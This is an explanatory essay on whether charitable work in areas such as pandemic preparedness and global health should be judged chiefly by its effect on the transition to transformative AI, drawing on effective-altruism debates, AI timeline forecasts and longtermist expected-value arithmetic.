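# Judging work in other cause areas by its effect on the AI transition

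## The question and the terms it uses

A donor with a million dollars to give is considering a charity that helps governments prepare for pandemics. The charity trains health officials, runs outbreak exercises and advises ministries on what to stockpile. An adviser recommends the grant and says it matters mainly because officials who have practised handling one fast-moving emergency will cope better when their governments have to handle advanced artificial intelligence (AI). The adviser considers the deaths it might prevent in a pandemic a smaller part of its value. If the adviser is right, the donor should compare charities by how much they help governments handle advanced AI, which probably none of them measures.

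People who work on global health, public reasoning, government reform and animal welfare now get similar advice. It comes mostly from effective altruism, a movement of donors, researchers and charity workers who try to work out which uses of money and time do the most good. The movement sorts its work into cause areas, which are broad problems such as global health or biosecurity, and the adviser's standard applies to all of them.

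### What the words mean

Transformative AI is AI that changes society about as much as the industrial revolution did, or more. The term comes from the funder Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), where Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, gave it a loose definition much like that one and then a more detailed version. Under the detailed version, any of the following would count:

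- AI that could do all the work of human scientists in developing a technology which then drives a transition on that scale
- AI that could do, at roughly human cost, the tasks that made up most full-time jobs in 2016 or more than half of all wages
- surveillance, autonomous weapons or some other AI technology that drives such a transition itself

Neither definition requires a humanlike mind, or even a system that is good at most things. Readers have often got this wrong. In *What Open Philanthropy Means by “Transformative AI”*, Muehlhauser reported that most people who encountered the definition misunderstood it. *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) compared four existing definitions and judged all of them somewhat ambiguous. It is unclear how much change counts as radical, and forecasters mostly avoid the problem by predicting something else, usually artificial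 general intelligence (AGI), roughly a system that can do any intellectual task a person can.

The AI transition is the period in which transformative AI arrives and spreads, and institutions adapt to it or fail to. It could last months or decades.

A theory of change is the stated chain of steps by which people expect a piece of work to produce its result. For the pandemic charity, it might be that the grant pays for exercises, the exercises teach officials to act on early and uncertain warnings, the officials move sooner in the next outbreak, and fewer people die. The direct benefit is the good a project does by its own stated aim, in this case the deaths prevented. An indirect effect, which some writers call a flow-through effect or ripple effect, is any later consequence beyond that. For example, survivors go on to work and raise children, and a ministry that performs well wins a bigger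 budget.

The adviser is relying on one kind of indirect effect, AI-mediated value, which is the part of a project's value that comes from changing how the AI transition goes. Here, that value depends on extra conditions. The trained officials must still be in post when an AI emergency comes, or have passed on what they learned. Their government must give them some say in the response, and habits that work against a virus must also work in an AI emergency. The charity has no particular reason to check these conditions, because its own theory of change doesn't depend on them. AI-mediated value can also be negative, for instance if a project leaves officials confident in procedures that don't fit the new problem.

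### Three claims that sound alike

Invented numbers help distinguish three claims people make about AI and other cause areas. Suppose the million dollars buys 100 units of direct benefit from the pandemic charity, in whatever unit the donor cares about.

How far AI shrinks the 100 depends on how fast the project pays off. Some people say AI makes other work useless and shrinks the number to almost nothing, because AI will soon deal with the disease anyway, kill everybody, or change the world so much that today's plans no longer fit it. But in the comments on *Preparing Effective Altruism for an AI-Transformed World*, an essay from early 2025, one reader estimated that the Shrimp Welfare Project, a charity that promotes electrical stunning, would keep half its cost-effectiveness even if the world were certain to end in ten years.

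Others say that AI work outweighs other work. On this view, the pandemic charity still does 100 units of good, but the same million would do 1,000 if it went to a group working on AI safety. Showing that the charity still does good doesn't answer this argument.

The claim is that other work is valuable chiefly through its effect on AI. Suppose the pandemic charity produces its 100 units directly and 900 more by improving the AI transition. The claim then holds even though the charity also has direct benefits. It leaves open whether the AI safety group is a better buy, since that group might produce 500 units or 5,000. The claim first affects choices within a cause area. A rival pandemic charity might stockpile masks, producing 150 units directly and none through AI. The rival is the better choice if a donor counts only direct benefits, but a donor who believes the 900 figure would fund the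 first charity's training instead.

People can easily switch from one claim to another without noticing. If a critic points out that bednets go on saving lives until AI arrives, the reply that AI work would do more good may be true, but it doesn't address the critic's point. Similarly, someone whose field has been called useless may answer that it helps with AI and conclude that it deserves as much money as AI safety, which doesn't follow.

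The word "chiefly" also needs care, because it implies that the usefulness of competent officials in an AI emergency outweighs everything else the charity does. That claim about size needs numbers, or at least an argument about numbers, to support it. Hardly anyone would deny the weaker claim that such officials are of some use.

### From 2013 to the turn towards AI

The reasoning is older than the current AI boom, and at first concerned the far future in general. Beckstead's doctoral thesis in philosophy, *On the Overwhelming Importance of Shaping the Far Future* (2013), argued that what matters most in expectation is the general course along which our descendants develop over the very long run. *Nick Beckstead on the Importance of the Far Future* (2013) is an interview published that July by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which works on the risks of advanced AI. In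 it, Beckstead explained that many outcomes depend on the path taken to reach them, so some present actions have ripple effects that set the later course, and these effects can matter vastly more than the immediate benefits. Beckstead also distinguished broad interventions, which raise general capacity, from targeted ones, which aim at a single challenge.

GiveWell's *Flow-through effects* (2013) brought ordinary charity into the discussion. In it, Karnofsky, who co-founded the charity evaluator, argued that people helped by bednets become more able to help others, who in turn help others. He thought it conceivable that these indirect benefits "swamp the first-order effects". Beckstead objected in the comments that if solving one problem does ten times as much direct good as solving another, one should expect it to do about ten times as much indirect good too, so the ranking doesn't change.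 He made an exception for projects that help people who are unusually well placed to help others.

Karnofsky answered with an example. Suppose we have a 10% chance of solving problem X, which would save 1,000 lives, and a 0.1% chance of solving problem Y, which would save a million. Counting only direct effects, work on X saves 100 lives in expectation and work on Y saves 1,000. Now suppose each person saved has a 1% chance of taking up whichever problem remains, with the same odds of success as ours. Solving X would then lead ten people to try Y, and together they would have about a 1% chance of solving it. Karnofsky concluded that X comes out ahead by a factor of about ten.

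That looks like a mistake, because the 1% applies only if we solve X, which has a 10% chance of happening. The indirect part is therefore 10% × 1% × 1,000,000, or 1,000 lives. This brings the total for X to 1,100, close to the roughly 1,000 for Y. But ten elevenths of X's value comes from its effect on Y. The adviser's claim has the same structure, with the pandemic charity as X and the AI transition as Y.

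Beckstead called the example an edge case because it relies on one problem being far more important than every other. A few days later he granted that it might apply where success is close to all-or-nothing and extremely world-changing, and that such cases were important to think about. Anyone who now values pandemic work chiefly for its effect on AI implicitly treats the AI transition as such a case. Toby Ord, another philosopher in the thread, objected that indirect effects can be real and good but still tiny compared with the direct ones, an objection the example does not address.

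The discussion continued that August in a call among Karnofsky, Beckstead, Carl Shulman, Robert Wiblin and Paul Christiano, recorded as *Flow Through Effects Conversation* (2013). Some people in these debates already expected that any influence on the distant future would come mainly through machine superintelligence, but few treated it as close. In 2016 Karnofsky committed only to a probability of at least 10% that transformative AI would arrive within 20 years, which he thought was enough to make AI a major priority.

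In early 2025, *Preparing Effective Altruism for an AI-Transformed World* argued that effective altruism had split into people who worked on AI safety and people who worked as if transformative AI were not coming. The essay assumed that AI would reshape the world within 10 to 15 years and called on every cause area to build AI into its theory of change. That March, the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours announced that it would focus more on AGI. Later in the year, the philosopher William MacAskill proposed that the movement adopt the whole AI transition, not only AI safety, as a mission.

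### How soon, and why nobody agrees

The date of the transition affects the adviser's argument in two opposing ways. If the transition is near, direct benefits that would have built up over decades are less certain, so a larger share of any project's value may come from its effect on the transition. But the project also has less time to produce that effect. If retraining a ministry's officials takes four years, it will finish too late to affect a transition that is settled in 2027, while many of those officials will have retired before a transition in the late 2040s.

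The strongest recent evidence that the AI transition is near comes from METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that evaluates AI models. On 5 November 2026 it published the results of an 11-week review inside Anthropic, a leading AI developer. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models had been rising since October 2025 at 1.9 times their earlier rate, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR guessed that the use of AI in Anthropic's own research accounts for about 80% of the current speed-up. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that the index covers tasks that are easy to check and may overstate the real gains. It also reports that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR considered most useful from the published report, so outsiders have to take METR's assessment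 largely on trust. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the cuts in a statement reprinted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), saying that the details could show other developers how to go faster.

Ramez Naam reaches quite a different conclusion in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, from November 2026. He uses data from OpenAI and Google on how AI performs in those companies' own work. The tasks there are messier than benchmark tasks, and AI can reliably finish only much shorter ones than benchmark trends and well-known forecasts imply. He finds that this gap grew at OpenAI between June and October. Naam has little comparable data from Anthropic, so his findings and METR's do not directly contradict each other. The pace of benchmark progress could double at one company while practical usefulness lags at two others.

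Forecasts made in 2026 range from 2027 to the middle of the century. At the short end, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, all expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 unless somebody deliberately slows progress. They mean roughly the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human team working without AI. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work arrives before 2028. Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer who follows the field closely, gives a somewhat under 50% chance of the superhuman researcher arriving in 2027 in *Quickly, There's No Time*. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said in October that he expects AGI within two to three years, according to The Free Press Journal's *'It's Soon'* (2026). In late November, Inc. Russia reported that his co-founder Shane Legg had raised his odds of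 AGI by 2028 from 50% to 65%.

The longest timeline comes from a panel of experts that the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed in April and May. Its median year for AGI is 2050, assuming AGI arrives before 2100. Lee (2026) explains in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* that the panel's AGI has to beat professionals in the top tenth on 90% of non-physical work, at no more than five times the human cost. That is much harder than automating research at one company, which explains some of the spread in forecasts. It can't explain all of the spread, because the white-collar milestone of Lifland and colleagues is at least as demanding and they think it may be little more than a year away.

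Track records don't settle the matter either. Todd (2026), in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of predictions and found that nearly everyone had underestimated the pace of AI progress. Superforecasters (people with the best records in geopolitical forecasting) underestimated it most. That is a reason to give less weight to a forecast of 2050, although 18 months of fast progress can't rule out a later obstacle.

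The short forecasts have also been unstable. At the end of 2025 the AI Futures Project, Lifland and his co-authors' group, moved its dates later. Its leader, Daniel Kokotajlo, then said "around 2030", and its model put superintelligence in 2034, according to The Independent's *AI ‘could be last technology humanity ever builds’*. By April, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) had moved the dates earlier again, with Kokotajlo's median for fully automated coding shifting from late 2029 to mid-2028. The METR report was the biggest reason for November's jump to 2027, and the public cannot see its best evidence.

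Mowshowitz concludes that a plan is bad if it needs the world to stay normal beyond 2027, or if it stakes everything on 2027 and has no fallback. By that rule, the pandemic charity would have to show the donor something its officials could do about AI within a year or so, and give a reason to think the training would still matter if the transition took another two decades.

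## The argument that value flows through AI

The adviser's view of the pandemic charity is a softer version of an argument that would have the donor ignore pandemics altogether. The harsher argument has three premises:

1. The value of the future passes through the AI transition. Whatever other cause areas achieve, the transition will cancel it, absorb it or redirect it, so they have no significant effect on the future by themselves.
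2. The only effective thing to do, then, is to make the transition go well.
3. Only direct work on AI makes it go well, for example research into keeping AI systems safe.

If all three hold, only direct AI work is effective and the pandemic charity should get nothing.

The adviser accepts the first two premises and rejects the third. If officials who have practised for pandemics also help governments handle AI, then training them makes the transition go better and is worth paying for by the argument's own standard. But this makes all of the training's value come from its effect on AI. To say "chiefly" instead of "all", the adviser has to weaken the first premise slightly, so that most of the future's value depends on the transition, but not all of it.

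People who work in other cause areas often dispute all three premises together, which makes sense if they only want to show that their work isn't useless. The adviser can't use all of their objections, because any benefit that doesn't depend on the transition is a reason to judge the charity by its own results.

### Whether everything passes through the transition

People who expect AI to solve the world's other problems need to explain how it would do so. An AI system could invent a better malaria drug, but factories would still have to make it, regulators would have to approve it and clinics would have to distribute it. GiveWell's *Metrics Report 2025* (2026) shows how distribution can break down. When stop-work orders and frozen payments disrupted foreign aid in early 2025, GiveWell approved 25 grants totalling $53 million to meet the urgent needs that followed. About two thirds of the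 money went to preventing and treating malaria, for which nets and medicines already exist.

The prediction is more convincing for problems that nobody profits from, such as malaria, than for factory farming, because meat companies will use AI too, perhaps to make their farms cheaper and larger. AI might also make cultured meat so cheap that investors build hundreds of plants at once and undercut the farms within a few years. Even then, shoppers would have to want the product and legislators would have to allow it.

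The risk that AI will kill everybody reduces the value of other work only in proportion to its probability. Toby Ord has put the risk of an existential catastrophe from AI (human extinction or some equally permanent ruin) at about 10% over a century. On that estimate, a project whose benefits all come after the transition keeps around 90% of its value. If the risk were 90%, the project would keep 10%, so the first premise looks far more plausible to people who think catastrophe is likely.

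Others say that AI will change the world so much that today's plans won't fit, and advise donors to save their money until those changes have happened. But today's AI safety methods may not fit future systems either, so the same advice would stop much of the work the argument is supposed to favour. An organisation that closes for five years while donors wait would also lose the people who would have known what to do next.

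All of these predictions are weaker if the transition is many events spread over years and countries. Suppose a researcher is working out how a poor country should build its clinics. If AI transforms health care there next year, the work is probably wasted. But if AI transforms software firms next year and doesn't reach rural clinics for another twenty years, the research could do good in the meantime. The first premise assumes that the transition reaches everything at the same time, and the forecasts of fully automated AI research don't establish that.

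Nuclear weapons prompted a similar forecast. In 1951, the philosopher Bertrand Russell predicted that, barring something quite unforeseeable, one of three things would happen before the end of the century: human life would end, civilisation would fall back into barbarism after a catastrophic loss of population, or a single world government would hold all the major weapons. According to The Japan Times (2016), his essay *The Future of Mankind* presented world government as the only alternative to the other two. None of the three had happened by the century's end. Nuclear weapons changed war and diplomacy a great deal, but countries still relied on conventional armies, statecraft and treaties, so work on those before 1945 kept much of its value.

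One failed forecast is weak evidence about AI, especially when it was chosen because it failed. The world may also have been lucky, since the absence of a nuclear war is consistent with either a 30% chance of one or a 1% chance. But Russell was a careful thinker who reasoned that a new technology left only a few extreme outcomes, and what happened was not among them. Anyone making the same kind of argument about AI should assign some probability to a future in which other work still has effects of its own.

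Some benefits also arrive before the transition, and later events can't undo them. A bednet lasts about three years, so even a steep relevance discount (a yearly reduction for the chance that AI has made a project obsolete) would take little from the value of its protection. But defenders of this objection tend to overlook how much of the benefit comes later. A net that saves a two-year-old gives her perhaps sixty more years, most of them after an early transition. If AI kills everyone in 2031, the net will have given her only a few years. Those years count in full, but counting the benefit as "a life saved" also includes the decades she would have lived after 2031.

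### Outcomes between good and bad

In the second premise, "going well" is a single target, which is reasonable if the likely futures are either very good or nearly worthless. The philosopher Nick Bostrom has suggested that this is roughly true. He proposed that people who want to do good impartially should maximise the chance of avoiding existential catastrophe, a rule he calls Maxipok.

*Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), a paper from the research group Forethought, calls this all-or-nothing assumption Dichotomy and considers arguments for it. One is that any reasonably decent civilisation will improve until it is close to the best possible. People may, for instance, run out of selfish uses for great wealth and spend the rest on doing good. But the paper argues that some selfish wants never run out, such as the wish to be richer than everybody else, and that a dictator might learn what is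 good and not care. People with moral aims can also be wrong about what is good and spend their fortunes on, for example, endless temples to a favoured god.

Another defence is that value has a ceiling, so nearly any pleasant future comes close to it. The ceiling would have to be conveniently placed, low enough for most surviving civilisations to approach but high enough that ours hasn't already done so. Suffering also doesn't seem to have a similar limit, since a hell with ten times as many inhabitants seems far worse, so bad futures would still differ enormously in value.

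The paper takes more seriously a third defence, that the best use of resources may be thousands of times better than nearly any other likely use, so a future that misses it is worth almost nothing by comparison. The paper takes no position on whether this is true, but points out that different groups could divide up the future's resources. If one group with the best aims controls 30% of them and the others waste theirs, the future has about 30% of its possible value, which is neither of the two outcomes Dichotomy allows.

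The possibility of divided resources is a good reason to reject a strict two-outcome picture, but nobody knows how likely the middling futures are.

Once middling futures are possible, a project can help in two ways, and the paper separates them with a formula. Let P be the chance of avoiding existential catastrophe and K the average value of the future if we do avoid it. The subscript b stands for doing nothing useful and x for taking the action:

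overall impact = (P_x − P_b) × K_b + P_x × (K_x − K_b)

The first part is the gain from making catastrophe less likely, and the second is the gain from making a surviving future better. The two can conflict. In the paper's example, a strong world government would cut the risk of extinction from bioterrorism from 1% to 0%, but it would also lock in authoritarian control and lower the value of the future by 5%. If K_b is 100, the first part is 0.01 × 100, or +1, and the second is 1 × (95 − 100), or −5. The world government would therefore do harm overall, but it would still be the right choice under Maxipok.

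For the adviser, this means other work could count in more ways. Better values or fairer institutions might improve the future through the second part without changing the odds of catastrophe. But the paper's main candidates are decisions such as who controls AGI, what rights digital beings get and how countries divide up space, and an outbreak exercise is only distantly related to these.

### Work outside AI that helps

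The third premise is that nothing outside AI makes a useful difference to the transition, which makes it the easiest to reject. *Minimal and Expansive Longtermism* (Greaves and Tarsney, 2023) lists several indirect ways to reduce existential risks from technology, including AI. Better education could produce more scientists able to manage the risks and voters who demand better policy. Better forecasting could give earlier warning of when advanced AI will arrive and who will build it first. Institutions that make better decisions would presumably act on such warnings sooner.

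Their caveat matters more to a donor than their list. Most of these projects also have large benefits now, so governments and big foundations already spend heavily on them. An extra million dollars for education may change so little that it does less good than the same sum given to the best ordinary charity, even counting its effect on existential risk. Greaves and Tarsney make exceptions for forecasting, which few people fund, and for health systems in poor countries, which are badly short of money. The second exception is encouraging for the pandemic charity.

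The direction of an indirect effect can be uncertain too. Some people argue that faster economic growth would get humanity through its most dangerous period sooner. But if people's values tend to improve with time, faster growth could bring AGI before those values have improved enough. Greaves and Tarsney can't tell whether growth raises or lowers existential risk on balance.

Direct AI work also has uncertain effects on the AI transition. Worry about AI risk helped motivate the founding of AI companies, which then sped up the technology. In the discussion under *Prioritizing x-risks may require caring about future people*, one participant doubts that past efforts on AI risk have done more good than harm, apart from building up the field. So a health project's uncertain effect on AI is not enough reason to prefer an AI project.

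All this disposes of the third premise as stated, but the adviser's "chiefly" still needs numbers.

### An accounting formula

A single sum brings the disagreements together:

value = direct benefit before the transition + (change in the chance of a good transition × what is at stake) + direct benefit that survives the transition

On the harsher argument, the first and last terms are near zero and only AI work has a middle term. The adviser says that the pandemic charity also has a middle term, and that it is the largest of the charity's three terms. The middle term represents a good transition as a single outcome, so anyone persuaded by *Beyond Existential Risk* should add a fourth term for how much the work improves or worsens the future if humanity survives.

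How large the middle term has to be depends on what a million dollars buys elsewhere. GiveWell's *Our Top Charities* (2025) gives average costs per life saved for its four recommended programmes in 2022–2024, ranging from $3,500 for vitamin A supplements to $5,500 for bednets. At those rates, a million dollars saves roughly 180 to 285 lives. According to its metrics report, GiveWell directed $427 million in its 2025 metrics year and expects to save about 86,000 lives, or about one for every $5,000. This is only a rough check on the range, because the money includes grants that aren't mainly meant to prevent deaths and the count of lives leaves those grants out.

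Take 200 lives as a round number. It covers the first and last terms together, since a saved child lives partly before the transition and partly after it. Now assume that a bad transition would kill all 8 billion people alive today, that a good one would kill nobody, and that nobody else counts. The middle term matches the 200 lives when

change in the chance × 8,000,000,000 = 200

The change has to be 2.5 in 100 million, or between 2.3 and 3.6 in 100 million across GiveWell's full range of costs. The true figure should be somewhat higher, because malaria mostly kills young children, who have more years left than the average person alive today.

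At the same rate, a whole percentage point would cost $400 billion, although the smaller change sounds easy to achieve. The discussion under *Prioritizing x-risks may require caring about future people* includes a similar break-even price of $234 billion per percentage point, or about $3,000 per life.

The pandemic charity would have to reach 2.5 in 100 million through a chain of events. Suppose, with invented odds, that there is a 1 in 100 chance that the trained officials are in a position to matter during an AI emergency, a 1 in 100 chance that the training changes what they do, and a 1 in 4,000 chance that the change decides how the transition goes. These multiply to 2.5 in 100 million, so the grant is worth 200 lives through AI, as much as a million dollars spent on GiveWell's charities. If each guess is ten times too high, the grant is worth only a fifth of a life through AI. Nobody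 has the data to choose between those two results, so on the facts alone the adviser's "chiefly" could be right or wrong by a wide margin.

### Counting future people

The figure of 8 billion leaves out everyone who hasn't been born. *The Case for Strong Longtermism* (2021), by the philosophers Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill, argues that future people vastly outnumber us in expectation, meaning when each possible future is weighted by its probability. Its most cautious estimate is 10¹⁴ (100 trillion) future lives, equivalent to 10 billion people per century for a million years. The Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* of the paper reaches the same number from a 0.1% chance that humanity lasts a billion years. The paper's main estimate is 10²⁴, which allows for space settlement and conscious digital beings, but Greaves and MacAskill recognise that readers may not want the whole case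 to rest on tiny chances of such speculative futures.

If a bad transition would prevent all those lives, the change that matches 200 lives saved today shrinks quickly:

| Lives at stake | Change in the chance of a good transition that matches 200 lives |
|---|---|
| 8 billion (people alive now) | 2.5 in 100 million |
| 10¹⁴ (cautious estimate) | 2 in a trillion |
| 10¹⁸ (low estimate) | 2 in 10¹⁶ |
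| 10²⁴ (main estimate) | 2 in 10²² |

Suppose the donor and the adviser agree on every fact, including that each million dollars given to the pandemic charity saves 200 lives directly and improves the chance of a good AI transition by one in a billion. The donor counts only people alive now, so the effect on the transition is worth 8 lives, and almost all the charity's value comes from the lives it saves directly. The adviser uses the cautious estimate of future people, which makes the same effect worth 100,000 lives, or 99.8% of the total. They disagree about what the charity is mainly for, and no study of its work could settle this because they already agree on the facts.

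If the change is between 2 in a trillion and 2.5 in 100 million, the answer depends on one's ethics. Above that range, the effect on AI is larger than the direct benefit even for someone who cares only about the living. Below it, the direct benefit is larger even on the cautious estimate of future people, though the main estimate could still make the effect on AI larger.

Greaves and MacAskill's example of a real project in the band is NASA's Spaceguard Survey, which had spent $71 million by 2012 on finding large asteroids near the Earth's orbit. They assume that an asteroid 10 kilometres across would have a 1% chance of causing extinction, and that advance warning would cut that risk by a twentieth. On these assumptions, each $100 reduced the chance of extinction by about 5 in 10¹⁶. On the cautious estimate, that is worth 0.05 lives, twice what $100 of bednets achieved at the 2020 price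 of $4,000 per life. If only the 8 billion people now alive count, it is worth about 0.000004 lives, and $100 of bednets does roughly 6,000 times as much good.

Greaves and MacAskill deliberately leave out any effect bednets have on the far future, which tilts the comparison in one respect. They allow that bednets could also be the best way to help the far future, but they think this unlikely and cite the worry about suspicious convergence, where one option conveniently turns out best on two quite different grounds.

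If the stakes are large enough, almost anything also matters chiefly for its effect on the far future. In what Greaves and Tarsney call the many levers argument, nearly every choice slightly affects economic growth, education or some other variable that slightly affects the far future. A more nourishing breakfast makes you more productive at work, which slightly increases growth. If 10³⁰ lives are at stake, that increase could outweigh the pleasure of eating. They find the argument suggestive but inconclusive. It is a problem for the adviser, because if even breakfast matters chiefly for the far future, the donor can't use that standard to single out pandemic training.

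A donor needs to know the size of the advantage, and estimates of it differ enormously. Greaves and Tarsney report that some people who favour work on existential risk think the best of it beats ordinary charity by 10 to 1 or less, while others think the ratio is 10,000 to 1 or more. In a simple model where each further dollar does less good, a ratio of 10 to 1 implies spending under 1% of world income on reducing existential risk, and 10,000 to 1 implies about 71%. An indirect project loses some of the advantage at every step between its own work and the transition. At 10 to 1, it can lose little before its direct benefit exceeds its benefit through AI, but at 10,000 to 1, even a weak connection to AI could matter more than the direct benefit.

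Some people owe help to those alive now, whatever the future holds. A health minister answers to patients, and a donor may have promised money to a particular clinic. The usual reply is that such duties affect what a person should do, but not how much good each option does. Greaves and Tarsney agree that someone who finds the implied sacrifices too demanding should give up the idea that we must always do what is best, and needn't revise any estimate of value. They add that the estimates still matter, just as people who refuse to give away 99% of their income don't conclude that poverty is unimportant. The minister could therefore accept the adviser's figure of 99.8% and still run the outbreak exercises for the sake of patients, choosing the version that also helps with AI only if patients lose nothing.

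## How an indirect effect travels and lasts

The earlier odds for the pandemic charity (1 in 100, 1 in 100 and 1 in 4,000) were guesses, and the result depended entirely on them. Better estimates have to start from how the charity's work could affect AI. Beckstead's distinction between broad and targeted interventions is the usual starting point. Targeted work, such as trying to stop an asteroid from hitting the Earth, aims at one specific effect on the far future, while broad work, such as improving schooling for talented children, relies on ripple effects that nobody can foresee in detail. A project can be targeted for one purpose and broad for another. The charity's outbreak exercises are targeted at pandemics, but any help they give with AI is a ripple effect.

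Beckstead illustrates the case for broad work with a story set in 1500. A man reads a novel that describes a telephone and decides to help future people talk over long distances. Drafting telephone designs would be pointless, because later inventors will know far more than he does. He would do better to become a teacher, or to resist political and religious threats to science. The EA Forum's encyclopaedia entry *Broad vs. narrow interventions* quotes the story and also gives Toby Ord's reply to such arguments. He argues that most existential risk now comes from technologies developed since about the mid-twentieth century, so targeted work should achieve much more than it could have in earlier centuries. Ord also points out that broad work receives tens of thousands of times more funding than targeted work.

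Ord's answer is more persuasive the closer the AI transition is. Someone in 1870, six years before Bell patented the telephone, could have done useful work on telephones. Beckstead left the question open in a July 2013 talk, *How to compare broad and targeted attempts to shape the far future*. He said that broad approaches looked more robustly good, but some targeted ones might have outsized returns.

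### Steps and paths

People mean different things by "broad". Robert Wiblin lists six possible meanings in *What is a ‘broad intervention’ and what is a ‘narrow intervention’*, including how many steps lie between the work and its result, how many separate paths lead there, and how many possible futures the plan would work in. A commenter suggested using "direct" and "indirect" for the number of steps, and "narrow" and "broad" for the number of paths. Bednets are then direct and narrow, because they work through one short path: someone distributes the net, a family hangs it up, and it keeps mosquitoes off. Promoting peace is indirect and broad, because it could reduce existential risk through many paths, each with many steps.

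The same reader was most suspicious of work that is indirect and narrow, because a mistake at any step ruins all the later ones. The adviser's case for the pandemic charity has had this form so far. Suppose the effect needs four steps, each with a 30% chance of happening if the previous ones have happened. The chance that all four happen is 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3, or about 0.8%.

Having several paths would raise the chance of an effect. The trained officials might handle an AI emergency themselves, or move to a new AI agency and train others there. Their ministry might keep an emergency-spending procedure that other ministries copy, or stay in touch with foreign counterparts it met during the exercises. The exercises might also teach ministers to listen to technical staff. If each of these five paths has four steps, each step has a 30% chance of success, and the paths succeed or fail independently,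 the chance that at least one path works is 1 − (1 − 0.0081)⁵, or about 4%.

But all five paths depend on governments still having influence over AI by then. If that also has a 30% chance and isn't already counted in the four steps, the 4% falls to 1.2%. Wiblin gives a similar example in which a campaign to change education policy could do good in many ways, but only after the law changes.

| Route to the effect | Chance that it works |
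|---|---|
| One path of four steps | 0.8% |
| Five separate paths of four steps | 4% |
| Five such paths that share one further step | 1.2% |
| One path that someone has divided into eight steps | 0.007% |

The last row shows how the method can mislead. Dividing four steps into eight doesn't change the overall probability, so each smaller step should be more likely. If people still guess 30% for each step out of habit, the estimate becomes more than a hundred times smaller. Wiblin suggests counting something as a step only if it is less than 99% likely, but he admits that the choice of what to lump together is still arbitrary.

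These percentages are only the chance that an effect reaches the transition, and the size of the effect matters too. Suppose the chance of a good transition rises by one in a million if any path works. Counting only the 8 billion people alive now, as before, one path is worth about 65 lives and five separate paths about 320, compared with the 200 saved directly. If all five paths also depend on the same further step, their combined value drops to about 96 lives. So whether the adviser's "chiefly" holds can depend on a single shared step.

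### Measuring something along the way

Nobody can list every path by which a broad project might affect the future, but researchers can measure things that many of those paths pass through. Shulman (2013), in *What proxies to use for flow-through*, proposes judging indirect effects by such proxies. His candidates include total economic output, population, income per person, schooling, test scores, life expectancy, peace between countries, the quality of institutions, and technological progress. There is some reason to think each matters later. For instance, as total output grows, defending the Earth against asteroids takes a smaller share of income.

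Shulman is unsure how life expectancy relates to long-run outcomes. Older populations tend to be less violent, but older people also hold views from earlier times, which is bad if morality is improving from one generation to the next. He is more confident in test scores, citing economists who find that the scores predict a country's economic growth and that years of schooling are a poor measure of what pupils learn.

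Shulman warns that raising a proxy from outside may break its correlation with other outcomes. Rich countries, for example, differ from poor ones in the values their citizens report in surveys, but today's correlation doesn't show what causes the difference. If high incomes cause it, giving people money should eventually change their values. But if good government causes both the incomes and the values, a donor could raise incomes for years without changing the values.

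Proxies can also fail because people start working to raise the number. *Against proxy* cites Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. If donors paid the pandemic charity according to ministries' scores in outbreak exercises, the charity could raise the scores by rehearsing the same outbreak every year. The officials would then be good at that exercise but perhaps no better at handling other kinds of emergency, which is the skill the adviser wanted to buy.

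Proxies are attractive mainly because people can check them. *Five ways to handle flow-through effects* finds research on proxies more verifiable and better grounded in data than guesswork, but very slow, costly and perhaps impossible for most questions. Slowness is a particular problem here. A ten-year study of whether trained officials make better decisions in unfamiliar emergencies would be worth having, but if the shorter forecasts are right, its results would arrive after the transition.

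### Arriving in time

Even when work in another cause area is strongly linked to AI, it is useful only if its effect arrives in time, survives the changes AI brings, and does more good than harm.

The first condition concerns a window of time, because effects begin and later fade. Suppose the charity's training starts to make a difference in its second year and has worn off by the end of the seventh, as officials retire and ministries reorganise. If the decisive choices about AI are equally likely to come in any of the next twenty years, there is a 30% chance that they fall in those six years. A slower programme with longer-lasting results might have the same odds, because its effects would begin too late for the early dates but still be present for later ones.

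An effect can also disappear because somebody else would have produced it later. Beckstead separates speeding up development from changing its course. If Edison hadn't invented the light bulb, another inventor would have, so Edison mostly gave people light bulbs sooner. The framers of the US Constitution, by contrast, could easily have written a different document, and it was hard to change once in force. If the ministry would have started outbreak exercises two years later anyway, the charity has added two years of better-prepared officials. That is still worth having in a pandemic, but it helps with AI only if the choices about AI come while the ministry is ahead of where it would have been.

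### Surviving the change

*The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism* (Tarsney 2020) gives a precise version of the worry about fading. It considers two actions we could take now and how much they differ in the chance that the world will later be in some desirable state, such as having just political institutions. Under the hypothesis Tarsney calls Weak Attractors, this difference may be large in a hundred years and still shrink so quickly that choosing one action over the other has almost no expected value in the far future.

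The evidence Tarsney cites is suggestive. Studies of social, economic and technological forecasts consistently find that accuracy falls as the date gets further away, and one concluded that long-term forecasts did worse than random guesses. But "long-term" in this literature usually means ten years or more, and he knows of no collection of forecasts for more than a century ahead. The forecasters were also mostly predicting events, whereas a donor needs to predict what difference an action makes.

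The adviser can partly answer this, because the effects of the training only have to last until people make the important choices about AI, not for a million years. Those choices might then last by themselves. Ord's *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory* describes the general case, in which a society could settle into any of several long-term equilibria and an early action affects which one. If the AI transition works like that, influence that fades within ten years could still have permanent results. Otherwise, the effects of even a large influence on the transition may fade afterwards.

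An indirect effect is still less likely to last until the AI transition than to last equally long in an ordinary decade. The animal charity Anima International asked two researchers who mostly think about AI how animal advocates should prepare for the transition. They expect a "paradigm shift", possibly a gradual one, after which today's assumptions about companies, governments and the economy no longer hold. They count an intervention's effects after the shift as roughly zero unless somebody can give a specific reason why they would persist.

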